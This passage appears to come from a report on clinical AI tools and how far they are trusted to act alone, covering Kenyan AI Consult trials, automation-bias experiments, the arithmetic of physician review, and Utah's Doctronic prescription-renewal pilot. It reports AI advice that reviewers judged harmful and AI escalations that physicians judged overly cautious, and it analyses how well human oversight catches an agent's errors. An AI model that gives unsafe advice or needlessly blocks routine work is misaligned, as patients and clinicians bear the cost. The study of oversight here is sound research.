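Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author quoted by the University of Birmingham, makes this point about common illnesses that clear up without treatment. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is a treatment error, but the cold still goes away. The 2025 study's figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone said they were not feeling better.

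Even a real reduction in errors can therefore have a very small effect on outcomes. Suppose 2% of patients have a treatment failure, and treatment errors cause half of those failures. Preventing 13% of the errors would then prevent about 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

Better notes may also partly reflect better writing, since officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record and improve a plan on paper more than in practice. The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they examined. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever, to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. They spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run.

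Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Finding high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke ten years later but won't change how the patient feels next week. Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a poor measure of the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some patients are dissatisfied when an officer rightly refuses them antibiotics.

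The trial may also have underestimated how much the tool can help. Its officers did not get the extra encouragement to use AI Consult that Penda had given in the earlier study. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before the trial, and Korom and colleagues found signs that officers learn from it. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the 2025 study.

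### What clinical officers did with the advice

In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% somewhat or wholly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. At least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been to follow only part of the advice, because officers followed all or none of it in only 427 cases.

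The panel's harsh verdict may sometimes be wrong. The physicians read the record but did not see the patient, so they could miss a good reason for ignoring an alert. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who could not keep tablets down, even after recording the vomiting.

The review also covered only red alerts, so it could not measure how often AI Consult missed a problem. The 2025 study offers some evidence on this. Physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the tool's last response about treatment was red, and in 33.6% of visits where it was green. The colours did reflect risk, but a green response was weak evidence that the treatment was right.

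An audit of the first version suggests that officers were also poor at filtering out bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The officer's final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of those (58%). By contrast, officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

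Part of the gap between 58% and 22% may come from how the reviewers defined harmful advice. The researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns and found that AI Consult had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. Officers who tend to keep their original plans would therefore produce this gap even if they did not overtrust the tool.

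### What this means for the dispute over autonomy

These results give supporters of autonomy real evidence for the claim that human reviewers hinder clinical AI. Officers did not follow 232 red alerts. Even if those had included all 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones, the other 190 would have been acceptable or neutral, so the officers would have rejected more than four reasonable recommendations for each bad one they stopped. The true ratio was probably worse, because they are unlikely to have caught every bad one.

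However, ignoring reasonable advice does not always harm the patient. An officer might skip a recommended test or a fuller history that would not have changed the treatment. The trial did not detect fewer treatment failures among patients whose officers had the tool, so it gives no direct evidence that following more of the advice would have made them healthier.

Opponents can point to the 42 bad recommendations, which would all have taken effect if an agent had acted on them automatically. The errors in cases marked with a green tick should worry them more, because an agent that escalates only when it detects a problem would not have escalated those cases. Ranji's point about processes and outcomes also applies, since physicians rated over 90% of the red alerts as safe and appropriate but patients did not measurably benefit.

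The results also raise doubts about relying on a clinician's judgement as the main safeguard. Officers had full control over every decision, and by the panel's standards they often made poor ones. But Penda's coaching halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert in about seven weeks, which suggests that a clinic can get more from good advice without letting software act alone. Experiments on automation bias test clinicians' judgement as a safeguard more directly.

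An agent might help by taking some actions without controlling treatment. During the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and re-examining the child's breathing. The alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. A system allowed to page a second clinician when a red alert goes unanswered could respond to a case like this, and a false alarm would take a few minutes of that clinician's time.

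### PreA and the specialist visit

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that does more of the work itself. PreA interviews patients on a phone about their symptoms and medical history before they see a specialist, then writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

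Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a 28.7% reduction. The specialists also spent about 15 seconds reading each report, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. The patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time in conversation increased. Despite the shorter consultations, they rated communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

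Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the comparison group's reports. The comparison reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so the gap is weak evidence of the quality of PreA's reports. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have influenced their ratings.

Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. They trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on those who had not, and it did little better than chance. This is some evidence against copying, which the design also made harder by showing the report on the patient's phone instead of in the hospital record. But the result also gives no sign that PreA improved the specialists' decisions. The main outcomes were consultation time, coordination and ease of communication,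 none of which measures whether patients recovered.

Patients who used PreA alone had about the same results as those who had staff help, and Tao and colleagues take this to confirm its "autonomous operation capability". In this trial, autonomy meant that patients could complete the interview without an assistant. A specialist still saw every patient and made every treatment decision, so PreA, like AI Consult, only gave advice.

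### Trials of advice do not test autonomous action

None of these studies tested an agent that treats patients without a clinician's approval. Their results depend on how clinicians respond to advice, and an agent acting alone would remove the clinician's decision. It could do better by carrying out good recommendations that clinicians would ignore, or worse by carrying out bad ones that they would stop. The Kenyan results can't show which effect would be larger.

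AI Consult also relied on clinical officers to examine patients, decide what to write down and make a first plan, which the model then checked. In three of the 12 safety reports from the 2025 study, the tool could not have prevented the problem because the officer had not recorded the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete. An agent handling a visit alone would have to gather the necessary information itself.

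A direct test would compare patients whose AI agent acts without prior approval with patients whose clinician must approve each action. Ruling out an increase in treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.5% would require about 37,000 patients, nearly four times as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled, assuming conventional statistical standards and that trial's allowance for differences between clinicians. Utah's prescribing pilots let software act on real prescriptions, but they cover a much smaller range of decisions than a clinical officer makes in a day.

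## Does clinician review catch an agent's mistakes?

The Kenyan clinical officers were free to ignore AI Consult, and physicians who read the records thought the officers often did so without good reason. Requiring prior approval likewise leaves a clinician free to reject an agent's proposed actions. This requirement protects patients more when the clinician notices more of the agent's mistakes and rejects fewer of its correct proposals.

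Reviewers miss mistakes in two ways. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls it a commission error when a clinician follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it. An omission error occurs when the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

### Following bad advice

In the best-known experiment on commission errors, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the very experienced radiologists gave the correct score 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced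 radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested the same weakness with a language model. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the recommendations, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

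Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the recommendations given to the second group were sound, so if the averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably closer to 28 points. Training in AI did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group.

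Neither experiment included doctors working without AI, so they show that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than right advice, but not that it leads to worse decisions than no advice. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

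Experience helps clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, but how much it helps varies between experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists did much worse than these senior residents when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This may be because the residents were given the findings in writing, so a well-trained reader could see that the risk estimate did not fit, while Dratsch's radiologists had to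 interpret the images themselves.

In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), which understates the danger because the 560 include the cases where the AI's advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

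### Missing what the agent left out

Researchers have studied omission errors much less. Most experiments with language models measure whether doctors adopt a wrong recommendation, and few test whether they notice an omission from an otherwise good one. Still, Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, and the Kenyan study found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that AI Consult had marked green.

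This gap is serious because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and prior approval is least able to stop them. The experiments on bad advice therefore probably overstate how well review works, since they mainly test mistakes that a reviewer can see.

### When a team beats its better member

Clinicians usually do better with AI than without it. Gupta, in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the same analysis and adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed its work to the other.

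In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI, whether they saw its opinion first or second, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. Sánchez, who treats the Goh trial as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, therefore now looks too pessimistic in concluding that AI has not been shown to help there.

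A team of two can outperform its better member only if the two make different mistakes and whoever makes the final decision can tell which of them is right when they disagree. Doctors and language models often make different mistakes, but telling which is right is harder, as an experiment in dermatology shows.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer they saw CORA's answer and its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

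This is a gain for physicians, as the paper says. But its counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better still by copying all of its answers. They could have beaten CORA by choosing correctly between its answer and their own, since at least one of them was right at the start in 692 cases (94%).

The outcome depended on the 219 cases in which either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 141 (64%). To beat CORA, the physicians had to choose the right answer in more than 78% of these disagreements, but they did not have to know more dermatology than it did.

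### The arithmetic of review

We can read the same counts as a test of review by supposing that CORA's answers were an agent's proposals and the physicians decided what took effect. CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those cases, so they caught about a third of its errors. They also gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or about 10%. Review would have raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%.

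Automation bias explains only some of the 61 errors that the physicians failed to catch. In 17 cases, they had started with the right answer and then abandoned it. In the other 44, they were already wrong before they saw CORA's answer. Warning them against trusting AI would not have helped them catch those 44 errors, because they didn't know the right answer and so couldn't tell that CORA's was wrong.

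These were exam-style questions, and nobody told the physicians to overrule only dangerous answers, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic. But the same problem arises in a hypothetical example with a better agent and a better reviewer. The agent prepares 10,000 actions and gets 4% wrong. A doctor reviews them all, catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct actions.

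- The agent makes 400 errors, and the doctor catches 200 of them.
- The doctor also overturns 3% of 9,600 correct actions, which adds 288 errors.
- The total is 200 + 288 = 488 errors, or about 4.9%.

The doctor's review makes the agent's work slightly worse, even though the doctor catches half of the errors, a larger share than the physicians in Chanda's study caught. To avoid this, the doctor could overturn no more than about 2% of the correct actions.

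Review may still be worthwhile if it catches the severe errors. Suppose 40 of the agent's 400 errors are severe, and the doctor spots 36 of those but only 164 of the 360 minor ones. Suppose also that overturning a correct action causes only minor harm, such as an unnecessary phone call.

| Errors per 10,000 actions | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors by the agent | 40 | 4 |
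| Minor errors by the agent | 360 | 196 |
| Correct actions overturned | 0 | 288 |
| Total | 400 | 488 |

The total still rises to 488, but severe errors fall by 90%. Review prevents 36 severe errors and adds 124 minor ones, so it is worthwhile if a severe error is more than about three and a half times as bad as a minor one, as an overdose plainly is compared with a delayed renewal.

Both assumptions can fail. If one in eight of the overturned actions did severe harm, for example because the doctor cancelled a blood thinner that the patient needed, there would again be 40 severe errors, the same number as without review. Reviewers may also miss the most dangerous mistakes. A tenfold overdose may stand out, but a falsely reassuring risk estimate looks the same as a correct one. In Dusunceli Atman's experiment, junior residents' accuracy on the cancer cases fell from 92% to 48% when the AI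 estimated a low risk, and the residents as a whole were about as likely to follow wrong estimates in cancer cases as in the others.

Reviewing also gets harder as the agent improves. A doctor who checks 100 drafts a day would encounter four errors daily from this agent. If a later version made one error in 1,000 drafts, the same doctor would encounter one every two working weeks and would find it hard to stay alert for it. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

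### Time and workload

A doctor with 120 renewals to approve can spend 20 seconds on each and finish in 40 minutes. Spending three minutes on each, enough time to open the record and look at recent results, would take six hours. An agent may therefore save a clinic a lot of time because the doctor isn't checking much.

Studies do not show that language models reliably save doctors time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a confidence interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. It also found that documentation improved with AI but that factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. A doctor who wants an accurate record would have to search those notes for mistakes, which takes longer than quickly approving them.

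*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 diagnosis trial, physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565. The difference was not statistically significant. The *AI Consilium* review reports that when Goh and colleagues later tested treatment and management decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Kenyan officers with AI Consult also took longer and made fewer errors. This is what one would expect if clinicians think about the advice before they act on it.

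A Swedish breast screening trial is the best evidence that AI can reduce work without harming patients. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported group required 44% less reading work and had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a possible sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI support.

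The MASAI trial tested one narrow task, with a single question to answer about each mammogram and a later check on the answer. It also started with two readers per mammogram, so there was duplicated work to remove, whereas most clinics have no second doctor to spare for a prescription renewal. The trial supports using AI to decide where human attention should go, but it gives little support to having one doctor sign hundreds of decisions of different kinds.

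### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch errors only while they can still do the task themselves. If doctors stop practising a task because an agent does it, the share of errors they catch may fall year by year with no visible change in the clinic's approval process.

Sánchez's review found direct evidence of such a decline in clinical practice only in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely, and found that the adenoma detection rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%.

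Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious and calls it a signal that needs confirmation, because it comes from a single before-and-after study. That design can't separate a loss of skill from other changes over the same period. Doctors may have been busier, or the patients they later examined without AI may have had fewer adenomas. The study also can't show whether the decline would last or how quickly practice would reverse it. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to regular work with or without AI and then test them all unaided.

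Even if the decline is real, patients were not necessarily worse off overall, because doctors find more adenomas when the AI is on. Such a decline would matter most when doctors review an AI's work, since their job is then to notice its mistakes. Approving an AI's prescriptions might erode skill faster than AI-assisted colonoscopy does, because an endoscopist still has to look at the whole bowel, while an approver can sign without opening the record. Nobody appears to have measured this.

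Trainees may face a larger risk. Liu, Han and colleagues call it "never-skilling" when doctors rely on AI before learning to reason through cases themselves. In Dusunceli Atman's experiment, senior residents resisted wrong estimates and junior residents did not. A hospital that lets junior doctors learn prescribing by approving an agent's drafts could deprive them of the practice that makes senior doctors good reviewers.

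### What makes review more than a signature

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's explanation helps doctors spot its mistakes, as hospitals often hope. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from images and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses with reasons gave no clear benefit over working without AI.

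Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors, but part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not, a difference that would raise the accuracy of a doctor who always followed its advice by five percentage points. The advantage over working without AI also shrank to 4.6 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length.

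Explanations have done little to improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI is systematically wrong. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and adding visual explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Citations can make bad advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no supporting source kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the sources themselves, those who were easier to persuade may also have been more likely to see support. But the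 danger is plausible for agents that retrieve real guidelines and apply them to the wrong patient. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice, which they adopted 76.9% of the time when they saw support for it and 34.0% when they did not.

Warnings have better support so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

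The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. All three models could miss a real error that comes from a misleading record, and the doctor would then see a green light beside it. Still, the approach is sensible because it directs the doctor's limited attention to the cases most likely to be wrong.

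Doctors may also review better if they think about the case before they see the agent's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. Liu, Han and colleagues describe a teaching method, DEFT-AI, that requires trainees to state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. But AI helped physicians in either order in Everett's trial, which is a reason not to make this a universal rule. Forming an independent opinion on every case also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A clinic could require an independent opinion only for decisions where a mistake would be severe, or for a random share of cases to keep doctors in practice.

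The effort of rejecting a draft matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written justification and a new order, a busy doctor will approve some drafts that should have been rejected. The software could make changing a dose or requesting a blood test as easy as approving the draft.

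Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a pooled result from 74 studies, in which adding a human to a stronger AI lowered performance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed those studies and argues that the result reflects experiments designed with too little attention to how people learn. A doctor who approves renewals and never hears what happened to the patients cannot learn which of the agent's drafts to distrust. Most of the research doesn't follow what happens to patients either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that they mostly measured short-term performance on a task.

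A clinic could test how well its doctors catch errors by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and using software to keep those drafts from reaching a pharmacy. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share doctors catch to within roughly ten percentage points. The errors should include missing tests as well as wrong doses, and a second doctor should check a sample of rejected drafts to see how many were correct. If the doctors catch 15 of the 100, requiring their approval provides little protection.

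## What have the Utah prescribing pilots shown so far?

Utah plans to require a physician's prior approval only in the first stage of its AI prescribing pilots. The pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, where the state suspends certain rules for a supervised, time-limited trial of a product. In the oldest pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. All the results the state released in May 2026 come from the first stage. They show how often physicians agreed with the AI, but not what happens to patients when it prescribes alone.

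### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic offers a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. It began renewing prescriptions in December 2025 for $4 each, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For the patient who wants more lisinopril, it would work like this:

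1. She reads and accepts a notice that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and where she can complain.
2. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
3. She uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the name, drug and dose. If it can't, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support.
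4. Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
5. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It also asks whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
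6. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
7. The prescription goes to her pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. In the first phase a physician must approve it beforehand. The pharmacist can refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician.

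Before the launch, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient has taken for years still suits her.

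### The drug list and the missing record

The list contains about 190 drugs, including lisinopril, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances (drugs legally restricted because people may misuse them), injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list seems to include some. Clinicians check potassium in patients on lisinopril, and the same memorandum treats kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list.

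Doctronic's AI does not automatically receive laboratory results. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. According to the memorandum, a full health record might also show kidney function, blood pressure over time, a recent pregnancy, or a specialist's note that the patient should stop the drug. The clinic's agent in the earlier lisinopril example could find the eight-month-old potassium result by searching the record, but Doctronic's AI has to ask the patient, who may not know that a test is overdue.

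The office responds that many ordinary renewals use no more information than this. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics work through renewal requests in a queue. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares Doctronic with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that an emergency physician can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know her, and that the full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

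The office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's record or provide a free telehealth visit. It rejected this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. However, patients without a doctor could still have qualified by accepting the free visit, which weakens this argument. The office instead recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. Utah's slides for its medical licensing board later listed better record access and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

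The memorandum also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding at each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and need current lab results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office proposed no similar test for lisinopril, although both drugs can disturb potassium levels.

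Flecainide and butalbital have been removed from the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital is a barbiturate found in some headache tablets.

### Three phases and the first 250 cases

Doctronic's agreement, as first written, set out three phases of physician review. Physicians would approve prescription renewals in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals to the pharmacy itself and physicians would check every one later. After that, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

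Reports differ on whether the 250 cases were a total or a separate count for each type of drug. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement set a single count of 250 across all patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the state has since changed the rule, and each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

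The change makes phase one much more informative. With about 190 drugs, 250 cases would have averaged little more than one per drug, and physicians might never have seen a renewal of some of them. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the new groups follow those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Even so, the cardiovascular class has more than 35 drugs, so its 250 cases would average about seven per drug.

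Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement calls for a check of every case. This matters because a 10% check would mean going directly from prior approval to sampled review, skipping the stage in which physicians see everything the AI does on its own.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

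The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that they were letting the pilot continue mainly because a licensed physician still approved every renewal, which they said kept the pilot at the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time.

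That reply addresses the present risk to patients better than it addresses the board's objection. It relies on the reviewing physician catching the AI's mistakes, which experiments suggest is far from certain. It also does not explain why a renewal would still be safe without a physician's approval. But if the office is right about how clinics handle their queues, many patients do not now get the careful reassessment the board described.

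Relations have since improved. The board and the office now have a joint working group, and the state has invited the board to examine the pilot's data. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote to the board's chair, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable.

### The first five months

The May data cover the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31%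 overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so it is unclear how precise the figures are. If physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

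Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal as it stood | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

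The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. This second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so the 9% is not an error rate. Physicians evidently differ about how much information a renewal requires. The State of Utah reported in its slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but if two physicians differ over several cases in every hundred, their rate of agreement with an AI is too crude to reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand.

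The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, who had reason to want the pilot to succeed. They started from the AI's recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. The state has begun an independent evaluation, and its findings should carry more weight than the company's.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. The state, however, said that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget. Tuning could reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table, but it could also let through some of the 193 that physicians thought necessary. It would also produce a different system from the one physicians had tested. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may make significant changes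 after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

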